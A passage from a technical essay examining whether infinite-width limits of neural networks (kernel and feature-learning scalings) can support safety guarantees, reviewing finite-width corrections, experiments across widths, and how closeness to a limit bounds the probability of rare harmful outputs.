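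where q_n is some quantity at width n, such as the average value of the kernel. Some of their results are theorems, which bound whatever they leave out. Others are calculations in the style of physics, which keep the largest terms and drop the rest. These are often accurate, but they put no upper limit on the error, and a guarantee needs an upper limit on |p_n − p_∞|.

### What the limit leaves out

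At finite width the outputs are not exactly Gaussian, the neural tangent kernel is random, and the kernel moves during training. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the first two effects take only a few lines to calculate. With the kernel scaling, Gaussian weights of variance 1 and an input of length 1,

$$\mathbb E[f(x)^4]=\tfrac34\Big(1+\frac5n\Big),\qquad \Theta(x,x)=1\pm\sqrt{\frac3n},$$

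where ± marks one standard deviation. A Gaussian with the same variance would give exactly ¾, so the excess is 5% at n = 100 and 0.05% at n = 10,000 (the tails can differ by more). The kernel varies between networks by 17% at the smaller width and 1.7% at the larger.

Huang and Yau (2019) proved a rate for the third effect in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*. The kernel changes during training at a rate of order 1/n, up to logarithms and a factor that grows with time. Earlier proofs had only given 1/√n, although experiments suggested 1/n.

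A correction of order 1/n to an average describes the ensemble of networks of width n. An individual network typically differs from that average by about 1/√n, which at n = 10,000 is a hundred times the size of the correction. A statement about one given network therefore has to start from that network's own initial kernel and correct only for how training changes it.

### Depth divided by width

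Depth makes the kernel more random. For ReLU networks with L layers of width n, Hanin and Nica proved that at initialisation

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb E[\Theta(x,x)]^2}\asymp e^{5L/n}.$$

The relative variance is this ratio minus 1. The symbol ≍ means that the two sides agree up to constant factors that do not depend on L or n. If those factors were 1, a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons would have a relative variance of 0.05, so the kernel would typically be within about 23% of its mean. Ten layers of 1,000 neurons would give the same value, because the estimate depends only on L/n. With 100 layers of only 200 neurons, the relative variance would be 11, and the standard deviation would be more than three times the mean. These figures are only indicative, because the constant factors are unknown. A factor of 2 in the ratio would raise a relative variance of 0.05 to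 about 1.1. The theorem therefore establishes how fast the randomness grows with L/n, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular kernel is nearly fixed.

Bahri and colleagues explain the ratio using a network without activation functions. Each layer multiplies the length of the signal by a random factor that differs from 1 by roughly 1/√n. Because the factors are independent, each layer adds an amount proportional to 1/n to the variance of the logarithm of the length. After L layers, this variance is proportional to L/n.

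Depth also makes the kernel move more. Hanin and Nica showed that the first training step on a single example changes Θ(x, x) on average by a fraction of about

$$\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n}$$

times the learning rate, where n₀ is the number of input coordinates. At fixed depth this shrinks like 1/n. If depth, width and input size all grow in proportion, it does not shrink at all, so even very wide networks under the kernel scaling can learn features if they are deep enough. Hanin and Nica add that training becomes numerically unstable unless L/n is fairly small.

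### Cutting off the chain of equations

To follow a moving kernel, we need an equation for how it moves. Write r_α(t) for the error f_t(x_α) − y_α on training example α, and choose units of time in which the learning rate is 1. Differentiating the kernel brings in a new quantity O₃, which compares three inputs, and differentiating O₃ brings in O₄:

$$\frac{d\Theta_t(x,x')}{dt}=-\sum_\alpha r_\alpha\,O_3(x,x',x_\alpha),\qquad \frac{dO_3(x,x',x_\alpha)}{dt}=-\sum_\beta r_\beta\,O_4(x,x',x_\alpha,x_\beta).$$

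The chain never ends, because each quantity depends on the next. But the later ones are small. By the calculation that Bahri and colleagues present, O₃ and O₄ are of order 1/n and everything from O₅ onwards is of order 1/n² or smaller. To find the correction to order 1/n, they

1. hold O₄ at its initial value, since only O₅ can change it;
2. put the limit's exponentially shrinking errors into the equation for O₃, and solve it;
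3. use O₃ to find how far the kernel moves;
4. use the corrected kernel to find the outputs.

Late in training, the network's outputs again evolve according to a fixed kernel, which differs slightly from the initial one. Bahri and colleagues call this "weak" feature learning.

The smallest example has one input x = 1 with label 0 and no activation function, so that

$$f=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_i a_iw_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac1n\sum_i(a_i^2+w_i^2),$$

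where λ is the kernel's single value. With λ = 2 and f = 1 at the start, the first-order correction puts the final kernel at 2 − 1/n. Here the equations can also be solved exactly, and the answer is 2√(1 − 1/n). At n = 100 the two differ by less than 0.0001.

Huang and Yau bound the neglected terms, which Bahri and colleagues do not. They proved that freezing O₄ changes the outputs on the training examples by an amount that shrinks like 1/n² (with factors that grow with training time), and that freezing a later quantity changes them even less. Their theorem requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, and training inputs of which any few are linearly independent. It also holds only up to a certain time, which is long enough to finish training only if the width is at least about (m/λ)³, where m is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel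 matrix. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is more than 10¹⁴ neurons per layer even if λ and all the constants equal 1.

### Corrections from diagrams

The coefficients in these expansions depend on averages over random weights, which become laborious to derive for deep networks. Particle physicists organise similar calculations with Feynman diagrams, graphs that each represent one term in a sum. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) gives rules for drawing such diagrams for the neural tangent kernel. To find a correction, one draws every diagram the rules allow at the chosen order in 1/n, translates each into a formula and adds the formulas. The result is a recursion for computing the correction from one layer to the next.

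They proved that the rules reproduce the known recursions at order 1/n, and used the rules to derive a new recursion for the kernel's mean. They then solved the recursions numerically and compared the solutions with random networks. For the fourth layer of a network with GELU activations, the corrected mean kernel closely matched an average over 100,000 sampled networks at widths above about 20, where the infinite-width value was visibly off.

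For ReLU, Guillen and colleagues confirmed that the mean of Θ(x, x) needs no correction at any width, as the one-layer example above illustrates. They proved the same for every activation function that scales in proportion to positive inputs. The mean for two different inputs does need a correction. Both results were consistent with a sample of five million ReLU networks. An exact mean is only limited reassurance, because individual kernels can still vary by 17%.

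These comparisons all use untrained networks. The rules cover the further quantities needed to predict training to order 1/n, but Guillen and colleagues did not test those predictions on trained networks. They treat only multilayer perceptrons and mostly stop at order 1/n. The coefficients are exact, but there is no bound on the sum of the later terms at a particular width.

### Fluctuations around the mean-field limit

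The infinite-width limit of a mean-field network already includes feature learning. A finite network differs from this limit because it has n neurons instead of a continuous distribution of them. At initialization, the neurons are independent samples from that distribution, so the squared difference between the network's output and the limit's, averaged over inputs, is about 1/n.

Training could enlarge this difference. Every neuron responds to the error of the whole network, so the neurons stop being independent. Mathematicians use the term propagation of chaos for results showing that they stay nearly independent. The standard proof gives each neuron an imaginary twin, which starts with the same weights but responds to the error of the infinitely wide network. If nearby neurons can drift apart at a rate of at most K, the proof gives

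$$\mathbb E_x\big[(f_n(x)-f_\infty(x))^2\big]\lesssim e^{Kt}\,\frac{\mathrm{poly}(d)}{n},$$

where d is the input dimension. This is a theorem, but it's useful only for short training. For K = 1 the exponential is about 22,000 at t = 10 and nearly 500 million at t = 20, and the width would have to grow by the same factor to compensate.

Adding random noise to the weights throughout training removes the exponential in t. The noise gradually erases the influence of the neurons' past states, so old differences shrink. The proofs need a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that the noise brings the neurons to equilibrium at an exponential rate. A penalty on large weights usually helps to satisfy this condition. *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) imposes the condition on the distribution of each neuron given all the others, and obtains an error of a constant divided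 by n. But when the noise is weak enough for useful learning, the neurons can approach equilibrium extremely slowly. Glasgow and Bruna (2026) point out in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* that the exponential then often reappears in the training time.

Glasgow and Bruna found a bound that needs no noise. They require instead that the limit learns quickly. Let ℒ_t be the infinitely wide network's loss at time t, less the loss of the best possible predictor. If the integral of √ℒ_t over all time is at most of order log d, and ℒ_t falls at least as fast as t^(−c), then with high probability over the initial neurons

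$$\mathbb E_x\big[(f_n(x)-f_\infty(x))^2\big]\lesssim \mathrm{poly}(d)\;n^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}\quad\text{for all } t.$$

If the loss falls like t⁻⁶, the squared difference shrinks at the full rate of 1/n, where n is the width. If the loss falls like t⁻³, the rate is only 1/√n, so halving the squared difference takes four times the width. The theorem has similar versions for finite training sets and finite step sizes.

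This is the best of these results for the second premise because it covers ordinary training without noise, holds throughout training and applies to nearly every individual network. It is limited to one hidden layer and smooth enough problems, and its constants contain a factor exponential in the integral of √ℒ_t. Using the result also requires showing that the limit's loss falls fast enough. Glasgow and Bruna checked this numerically on several synthetic tasks and found that it often held when the target was sufficiently smooth.

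### Neurons that specialise

The bounds grow with time because individual neurons can move away from their twins. Glasgow and Bruna track this distance for each neuron. New error of size about 1/√n enters continually. The interaction between neurons damps it, because the whole network responds when its output drifts from the limit's. But a neuron's distance from its twin grows when the neuron passes through a region where the loss curves downwards. If a neuron is near the top of a ridge and its twin is just across the crest, the two can end up in different valleys and compute different features.

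Random differences in starting weights average out when thousands of neurons do each job, but not when a small group does. Suppose that in the infinite-width limit exactly 0.1% of neurons always come to detect some unusual pattern, and that a neuron's random starting weights determine whether it is one of them. Networks with 1,000 neurons then have one such neuron on average, but about 37% of them have none. With 10,000 neurons, the average is ten and only about one network in 22,000 has none, but the standard deviation is still about a third of the average.

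A network without these neurons might differ from the limit only on inputs that contain the pattern, and this difference would hardly affect an average over inputs. A guarantee therefore depends on the width of the smallest group of neurons that does a relevant job, which can be far below n. Vaintrob and Hänni had the same worry about narrower networks.

### When the kernel changes a lot

The expansion around the kernel limit assumes that features barely change. In the feature-learning equations of Bordelon and Pehlevan, the strength of feature learning is γ₀ = γ/√n, where n is the width and γ is an extra factor by which the network divides its output. The kernel scaling has γ = 1, so γ₀² = 1/n, and expanding in 1/n is closely related to expanding in γ₀². Under μP, γ₀ stays at 1 at every width, so widening the network does not shrink the terms of the expansion in γ₀².

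The two-layer linear network from the section on feature-learning limits shows what goes wrong. Its hidden layer amplifies the direction of the labels by √(1 + γ₀²) when the labels have length 1. The series for this is

$$\sqrt{1+\gamma_0^2}=1+\frac{\gamma_0^2}{2}-\frac{\gamma_0^4}{8}+\cdots.$$

At γ₀ = 0.3, the first correction gives 1.045, and the true value is 1.044. At γ₀ = 3, it gives 5.5, but the true value is 3.16. Adding the next term gives −4.6, which is impossible because the quantity is an average of squares. The series diverges for γ₀ above 1, so further terms make the estimate worse.

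Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the first correction on a deeper case, a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, trained on 100 examples at γ₀ = 1. The approximation tracked neither the loss nor the hidden layers' correlations, while their full equations tracked both. They also derived the fluctuations around the feature-learning limit itself, which are of size 1/√n. This derivation is also in the style of physics, and it starts from a solution that already takes a lot of computation.

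Very simple networks need no expansion. Xu and Ziyin (2024), in *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, solved a linear network with one hidden layer exactly, at any width and from any initial weights, for data that vary along a single direction. Their formula splits the squared speed of learning into a kernel part and a feature-learning part. With standard Gaussian weights and the kernel scaling, it is proportional to about

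$$1+\frac{y^2}{n},$$

where y measures the size of the labels. At n = 100 the feature-learning part is 1% of the kernel part for y = 1, and equal to it for y = 10. Width alone therefore doesn't determine how close a network is to its kernel limit. The solution is a theorem about one given network, since it contains that network's own initial weights, but nobody has anything comparable for a deep non-linear network on realistic data.

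### Learning rates too large for the limit

The expansions also assume small training steps. Return to the smallest example, with one input and label 0, and take steps of size η. The output and the kernel then obey two exact equations:

$$f_{t+1}=f_t\Big(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{n}\Big),\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}\,(\eta\lambda_t-4).$$

At infinite width, the 1/n terms vanish, the kernel stays at λ₀, and training converges only if the learning rate η is below 2/λ₀. If λ₀ = 2, the threshold is 1, so at η = 1.5 the output doubles in size at every step.

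A network of width 10,000 behaves the same way at first. Its output starts at 1, passes 30 after five steps and reaches about 57 after seven. By then f²/n is no longer small, and the kernel drops sharply under the second equation. The output falls back to zero and the kernel settles near 0.15, less than a tenth of its initial value. Bahri and colleagues call this a catapult, because training throws the network into a flatter region of the loss. It happens for η between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀. Above 4/λ₀, training diverges at finite width too.

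The neglected terms were of order 1/n, yet they determined whether training converged. A wider network follows the infinite-width limit for longer, but only for a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of n, and then it departs just as drastically. Bahri and colleagues report that the same three regimes appear in experiments on many deep networks and datasets, although the upper threshold varies. A proof that a network stays close to the limit when trained with small step sizes does not cover training with large ones.

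### Which scaling serves safety better

Theorists disagree about which limit safety researchers should start from. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a 2022 textbook by Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin, expands around the kernel limit, treating the depth-to-width ratio L/n as small. One of its authors defends this choice on safety grounds, arguing that every real network has finite width and so learns features under either scaling. According to this author, the kernel scaling is close to common practice, and researchers can write down the solution at the end of training. Under μP, the author argues, there is no small quantity to expand in and those tools fail, so a safety researcher who adopts it can no longer calculate. The author adds that many practical networks, from simple perceptrons to GPT-3, work well with L/n between about 0.01 and 0.1, where the error from dropping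 later terms should be of order (L/n)².

Critics reply that the expansion becomes accurate just as the network stops learning features, and learned features are what safety researchers worry about. Under the kernel scaling, wider networks can perform worse because their hidden layers receive too little of the training signal, so developers of large models choose scalings that avoid the kernel limit. On this view, the calculation works because it describes a network whose ability to learn is impaired. Defenders of the textbook answer that more depth relative to width is not always better either, since it also makes networks from different random seeds behave more differently. An information-theoretic calculation in the book gives a best depth-to-width ratio at which the expansion still works.

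A small ratio of depth to width does not ensure that the first correction is accurate, because the error also depends on γ. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's calculation, the kernel's relative change is of order Lγ²/n. Their five-layer network of width 1,000 has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.005. Under the kernel scaling, its kernel would change by roughly that fraction, and the first correction would probably be enough. At γ₀ = 1, however, Lγ²/n is 5, and the correction failed. GPT-3's ratio therefore doesn't show that the expansion describes GPT-3, because its output scale and learning rate also matter. A developer could adopt the kernel scaling and small steps so that the calculation applies. The error estimate of (L/n)² would still be unproven, and a guarantee would require a bound on the dropped terms at widths far below the 10¹⁴ that Huang and Yau's theorem would need for CIFAR-10.

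## How closely trained networks follow the limits in experiments

A network may follow an infinite-width limit at widths far below those covered by any proof, and experiments can show where this happens. They mainly test the third premise of the argument from width, that the limit covers the architecture, data and training procedure developers use. They also give some evidence on the second premise, that real networks are close to the limit.

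### Early tests of the feature-learning limit

In 2020, Yang and Hu tested the μP limit on two tasks that depend on learned features. The first was Word2Vec, an early form of language pretraining that learns a list of numbers for each word, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. The lists are then tested on analogy questions, such as which word relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". The second was few-shot learning on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, where a network must classify new characters from a few labelled examples.

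On both tasks, the exact μP limit outperformed the kernel limit and every finite network, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. In the kernel limit, the embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random. With feature learning, the cities separated from the states as width increased. The performance comparisons used overall scores, so two networks with the same score could still fail on different questions.

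Yang and Hu trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 with the squared loss. They confirmed that as the width n grows, the largest usable learning rate falls like 1/n under default software settings and stays constant under μP.

### Default settings and the choice of loss

Many developers keep the default initial weights and use one learning rate for all layers. The theory behind μP implies that very wide networks with these settings either stop learning features or become unstable. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, point out that in practice such networks train stably and learn features. The best learning rate often falls only in proportion to 1/√n as the width n grows.

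Haas and colleagues found that narrow width and long training do not explain why real networks depart from the theory, because the discrepancy was larger in shallow networks that saw the data only once. The catapult effect could not explain it either.

The proposed explanation is the loss function. With a learning rate of 1/√n, wide networks produce very large outputs. Under the squared loss, the error signal is the output minus the label, so an output of 100 with a label of 1 gives a signal of 99, and training diverges. Language models and most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which first turns the output scores into probabilities. The error signal is then a probability minus a label, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the scores can grow with width without destabilising the hidden layers.

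Haas and colleagues proved this for deep multilayer perceptrons under stochastic gradient descent, with a learning rate proportional to n^(−α) and a fixed number of steps. With cross-entropy there are three regimes:

- If α is at least 1, the output scores stay bounded and the features freeze.
- If α is between ½ and 1, the scores grow like n^(1−α), but the activations and gradients stay stable.
- If α is below ½, the activations blow up too.

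At α = ½, features change by an order-one amount at any width in every hidden layer except the first. Default settings therefore have a feature-learning limit.

The experiments used perceptrons of width up to 16,384 on images, and GPT-style language models of width up to 4,096 (1.4 billion parameters), all trained for one pass through the data. In the perceptrons, the predicted exponents for how much each layer changes were already accurate at width 512. The largest stable learning rate fell with width n like 1/√n under cross-entropy and like 1/n under the squared loss. In language models trained with Adam, the best learning rate fell roughly like 1/√n, but closer to 1/n once the researchers removed the trainable parameters of the Layer Norms.

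An exponent describes how a quantity changes as the width n grows, but not how far a network of width 4,096 is from its limit. This particular limit is also hard to use for safety because its output scores are infinite, so its probabilities are 0 or 1. We can use it to find which word has the higher score, but not how often a real model would choose the other one. Suppose that at width 256 a harmful next word scores 5 below the only alternative, which gives it a probability of 0.7%. If the scores grew exactly like √n, the gap at width 4,096 would be 20 and the probability about two in a billion. If the harmful word had the higher score, its probability would approach 1 instead.

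### Kernel predictions at practical widths

The kernel limit describes ordinary training less well. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested its predictions in three areas.

The first was optimisation. Near the kernel limit, natural gradient descent should converge very quickly if the network's gradients barely change over the distance the weights have to travel. Wenger and colleagues measured this change in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 16 training points. The change exceeded what the convergence theorem allows, even at a width of ten million. The theoretical bound on the change shrinks with width n as n^(−1/6), so reducing the bound tenfold takes a million times the width. In a ten-layer image classifier with 400 training images, the change was orders of magnitude too large. But the theorem's condition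 is sufficient, not necessary, so these results do not show that the networks' predictions differ from the kernel's.

The other two tests measured behaviour. Some decision-making algorithms add a bonus for uncertainty to each action's predicted reward, and kernel theory prescribes its size. With networks of widths 100 and 1,024, the prescribed bonus was so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time and often did no better than choosing at random. Kernel theory also suggests that wide networks should forget little when they learn a new task, because their weights hardly move. This was true of small networks with one hidden layer. But when deeper image classifiers were trained to high accuracy on each task, their weights kept moving substantially at every width tested, and widening them did not reduce forgetting.

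Wenger and colleagues did not test μP. Haas and colleagues believe many such conclusions about wide networks would change at the larger learning rates their theory permits.

### Whether frozen features explain the kernel's weakness

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, attributes the kernel's weak performance to the optimiser rather than to its frozen features, which theorists usually blame. An infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature that training could produce. If training would move a neuron's weights from w to w′, the network can instead reduce the output weights of neurons at w and increase those of neurons at w′. Sernau proves that changing the output weights alone can reproduce any change in the distribution of hidden neurons. The optimisers differ because standard kernels correspond to stochastic gradient descent, while the most successful networks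 use Adam.

Sernau trained a six-layer transformer on web text for 40,000 steps with four versions of its perceptron layers: ordinary layers, layers with a frozen first matrix, a finite version of the standard kernel, and a kernel that imitates Adam. The standard kernel did worse than the frozen layers, which cannot learn features either, so the lack of feature learning does not fully explain the standard kernel's performance. The Adam-like kernel closely matched the frozen layers across a range of widths.

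Sernau replaced only the perceptron layers in these experiments, so the attention layers could presumably still learn features. The experiments, which Sernau calls cursory, do not show that the replacement would match ordinary layers. Sernau leaves that question to future work.

The theoretical argument concerns what an infinite layer can represent and does not bound the number of training examples needed. The Adam-like kernel is still a fixed kernel, so Hsu's lower bound on the examples needed to learn sparse parities applies to it. A real layer also would not contain the neurons that the argument selects, because in 100 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10³⁶ has a correlation of 0.9 with a given direction.

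### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

A kernel can do much better if it is computed from a pretrained network, because its fixed features are that network's gradients, which reflect what the network learned in pretraining. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) proved that fine-tuning a very wide model approaches kernel behaviour if the pretrained model can nearly solve the task with a suitable prompt.

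The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. The kernel performed comparably to fine-tuning on 12 tasks. With 16 examples per class, it classified the sentiment of film reviews with 88.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for fine-tuning. But its accuracy at sorting questions by type was 56.0%, against 80.3% for fine-tuning.

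On eight tasks, the course of training also met Malladi and colleagues' criteria for kernel behaviour. These criteria are loose. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and a kernel whose entries had doubled would still count as "fixed". They say they chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying data.

More recent measurements cover larger models. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses 100 texts about finance to compare the kernels of four language models before and after fine-tuning, and reports cosine similarities of at least 0.985. This measure ignores overall rescaling, and at 0.985 a kernel could still have changed in other ways by about 17% of its size. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measures the kernel of a 3-billion-parameter model on 256 samples. Reinforcement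 learning on tasks with checkable answers changed the kernel only slightly, and less than supervised fine-tuning did.

A nearly constant kernel does not by itself show how close a network's outputs are to the linear prediction. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with a penalty on movement away from the pretrained weights, and compared its predicted probabilities with those of its linearised version. On film reviews, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two was 0.54 without the penalty and 0.43 with a moderate one, while accuracy stayed at about 91%. The strongest penalty reduced the divergence to 0.32 and accuracy to 89.3%. With two classes, a divergence of 0.43 is roughly that between a model that gives one class a probability of 93% and a model that gives each class 50%.

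Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also proved a bound on the gap between a fine-tuned network and its linear approximation that does not require the network to be wide. The bound grows with training time and covers only the outputs on the training examples. Even a perfect linear account of fine-tuning would describe only what fine-tuning adds. If the pretrained model already misbehaves on some trigger, the linear model starts with the same misbehavior.

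### Agreement between networks of different widths

Pretraining needs a limit in which features change. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed test of the μP limit in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained μP networks of increasing width and used the widest to approximate the limit. The table gives the approximate width at which the loss curves nearly coincided.

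| Data | Network | Training | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (5 million small images) | Residual convolutional network | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Residual convolutional network | Four passes with altered copies | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (encyclopedia text) | Transformer | One pass | 4,000 |

Developers use networks of all these widths. The networks' losses agreed, and as width grew, their scores for the correct answer on individual test inputs, their attention patterns and the similarities between inputs in their hidden layers also approached those of the widest network. Networks with the kernel scaling did not show this agreement.

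On ImageNet and text, the agreement weakened as training continued, first in the narrower networks. Part of the difference came from the random initial weights, and averaging the outputs of several networks removed it. The rest was systematic, so an average of many narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one. Late in training, the excess loss shrank as a power of the width n. That power differed between tasks and was far from the 1/n predicted by expansions around the mean-field limit, so the first finite-width correction would not have been enough to describe these networks.

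Repeated passes over the same data caused larger differences between networks of different widths. On 200,000 images, the test loss converged as width increased, but the training loss did not, even for the widest networks tested. When half the labels were noisy, some averages of narrow networks beat averages of wider ones.

### What learning-rate transfer shows

Developers more often test μP indirectly, through the transfer of learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) includes an experiment on three-layer linear networks with widths from 128 to 8,192. After one training step, the best learning rate approached its theoretical limit as the width n grew, at about the predicted speed of 1/√n up to width 1,024 and faster beyond that.

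Hyperparameter transfer is less exact in practice. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that for several newer optimisers, the best learning rate under μP still rose with width, and late in training the features changed less and less. Two changes to the optimisers largely fixed this.

Successful transfer is also weaker evidence for the limit than it seems. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that in language models with the LLaMA architecture, the alignment that μP assumes between weight updates and a layer's inputs held only briefly at the start of training. After that, μP's reduction of the updates in wider networks was no longer appropriate. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, cancelled this reduction and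 so kept the features changing at the same rate across widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites evidence that μP's transfer works mainly early in training unless engineers adjust the weight decay.

Haas and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about alignment, finding that it hardly depended on width in transformers trained for about 2,000 batches. Part of the disagreement may arise because the two groups measured the size of a weight update differently. Kosson and colleagues summed the squares of all its entries, while Haas and colleagues used the largest factor by which it could stretch an input. Haas and colleagues argue that the sum of squares can mislead as updates accumulate in many directions.

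### The order of limits

Kosson and colleagues trace the loss of alignment to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch. An update changes a layer's output on a given token partly because of that token and partly because of the B − 1 others in the batch. If their contributions were independent, each would be smaller by a factor of about √n, and together they would add up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

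times the token's own contribution. A theorem that fixes B and lets n go to infinity makes this ratio vanish. In the LLaMA experiments B was 1,048,576, so at width 2,048 the ratio would be about 23.

The number of training steps T raises the same problem, because developers train larger models on more data. Suppose a network of width n were at distance T/n from its limit. For any fixed T, this distance goes to zero as n grows, so a theorem could correctly state that the network converges. But a common rule for language models increases the training text in proportion to the number of parameters. At fixed depth, doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters and therefore the text. With the same batch size, T also quadruples, so T/n doubles and the larger model is further from its limit.

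The real dependence on training time T is unknown, but the experiments suggest that it matters. Vyas and colleagues needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through Wikitext-103, about 100 million words. One of the LLaMA models had half that width and trained on 20 billion tokens. Vyas and colleagues state that their results support the limit only for a fixed training time, and they make no claim about width and training time growing together.

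Theorists have made more progress on depth. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves that width and depth can go to infinity in either order, or together, with the same result. The theorem applies to linear networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total, and it still requires a fixed number of training steps.

### Rare inputs

These experiments compare loss curves, accuracies, learning rates, scaling exponents and typical differences in predictions or kernels. None of them compares how networks of different widths behave on rare inputs. Vyas and colleagues come closest, because they compare predictions on individual test inputs, but they summarise the differences as a root mean square over the test set. Suppose two networks give the same scores except on one input in a million, where they differ by 10. Over all inputs, the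 root mean square difference is only 0.01. A test set of 10,000 random inputs would have a 99% chance of missing every such case, and the measured difference would then be zero.

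## Which kinds of closeness to a limit can bound a rare event

A proof that a network is close to a harmless limit may not give a useful bound on its harm rate. The fourth premise of the argument from width requires the closeness to be fine enough for rare events, and whether it is depends on how the theorem measures distance. At width n = 10,000, an error of 1/n in one measure allows a harm rate of one in ten thousand, while an error of the same size in another measure can limit the change in a one-in-a-billion probability to less than a tenth of a percent.

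### Three transfer rules

Suppose the detector marks an output as harmful when a score f exceeds a threshold τ. Let f_n be the real network's score and f_∞ the limit's.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Harm is such an event, so if the distance between the distributions of f_n and f_∞ is at most δ, then

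$$p_n\le p_\infty+\delta.$$

Other theorems compare the scores themselves. Suppose they differ by at most δ except with probability η. Whenever f_n exceeds τ, either f_∞ exceeds τ − δ or the two scores differ by more than δ. Therefore

$$\Pr[f_n>\tau]\le\Pr[f_\infty>\tau-\delta]+\eta.$$

If the scores differ by at most δ on every input, η is zero and

$$\Pr[f_n>\tau]\le\Pr[f_\infty>\tau-\delta].$$

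Suppose the network has width n = 10,000, the limit's probability of harm is one in a billion, and the error is 1/n. With total variation, the bound on the real network's probability of harm is about one in ten thousand, which is 100,000 times the limit's. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would give about the same bound. The second rule gives no better bound if η is 1/n. In both cases, the width would have to be a billion to bring the added term down to one in a billion.

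The third rule lowers the threshold by 0.0001 and adds no error term to the probability. Suppose the limit's score is Gaussian over inputs with standard deviation 1, and harm begins at 6, which the score exceeds with probability 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Lowering the threshold to 5.9999 raises that probability by 0.06%. With δ = 0.1, the probability would nearly double.

This works because a Gaussian score rarely lands just below the threshold. If harm begins at 0.5, a limit that scores 0.49995 on half of all inputs is safe, but the third rule would only bound the real network's harm rate by one half. The limit therefore needs a margin. If its score never exceeds τ − δ, the real network is never harmful, even on inputs an attacker chooses.

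Many theorems bound the mean squared difference between the scores. If that is at most ε, Markov's inequality gives η ≤ ε/δ². With ε = 1/n at width n and a generous δ of ½, this bound is 0.0004 at width 10,000, and lowering it to one in a billion requires a width of four billion.

### A nearly Gaussian output with the wrong tail

The total variation rule covers the worst possible event. In a simple network, we can calculate the actual error for common and rare events. We use the one-layer ReLU network from the section on finite-width corrections, with Gaussian weights and one fixed input of length 1. Only the weights are random, so each probability is the fraction of networks in which the event occurs.

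The output's variance is ½ at every width, as in the limit, and its fourth moment is ¾(1 + 5/n). Dividing the fourth moment by the squared variance gives 3 + 15/n, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. The difference, 15/n, is the excess kurtosis, which is 0.02 at n = 750.

An Edgeworth series corrects Gaussian probabilities using a distribution's higher cumulants. Let Q(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds z, g(z) its density and κ the excess kurtosis. For a symmetric distribution, the first correction to the probability of exceeding z standard deviations gives

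$$Q(z)+\frac{\kappa}{24}\,(z^3-3z)\,g(z).$$

At one standard deviation, the correction lowers the probability from 15.87% to 15.83%. At six standard deviations, the bracket is 198 and the density is 6.08 × 10⁻⁹, so the correction is 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, which about doubles the Gaussian probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁹. The next terms add 0.35 × 10⁻⁹, and numerical integration gives a true probability of about 2.4 times the Gaussian value.

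The extra probability comes from variation between hidden layers. As Favaro, Hanin and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks*, once the hidden layer is fixed, the output is exactly Gaussian, with a variance that depends on that layer. At n = 750 this variance typically differs from its mean by 8%. A variance 8% above the mean puts the threshold only 5.77 standard deviations away and makes the probability four times as large, while a variance 8% below the mean reduces the probability to about a fifth. The increases outweigh the decreases, so the average probability rises.

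The 5/n in the fourth moment also appears in the ratio Hanin and Nica proved for the kernel. It accumulates with depth, so ten layers of 7,500 neurons have about the same excess kurtosis as one layer of 750.

At n = 10,000, the first correction raises the six-standard-deviation probability by only 8%. The total variation distance is about 0.88/n, or 0.000088, so the total variation rule would allow the probability to rise by a factor of about 90,000. A bound on relative error would be far more useful, but it would need a stated limit on how far into the tail it applies, because the relative correction grows roughly like z⁴/n.

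### How fast random networks become Gaussian

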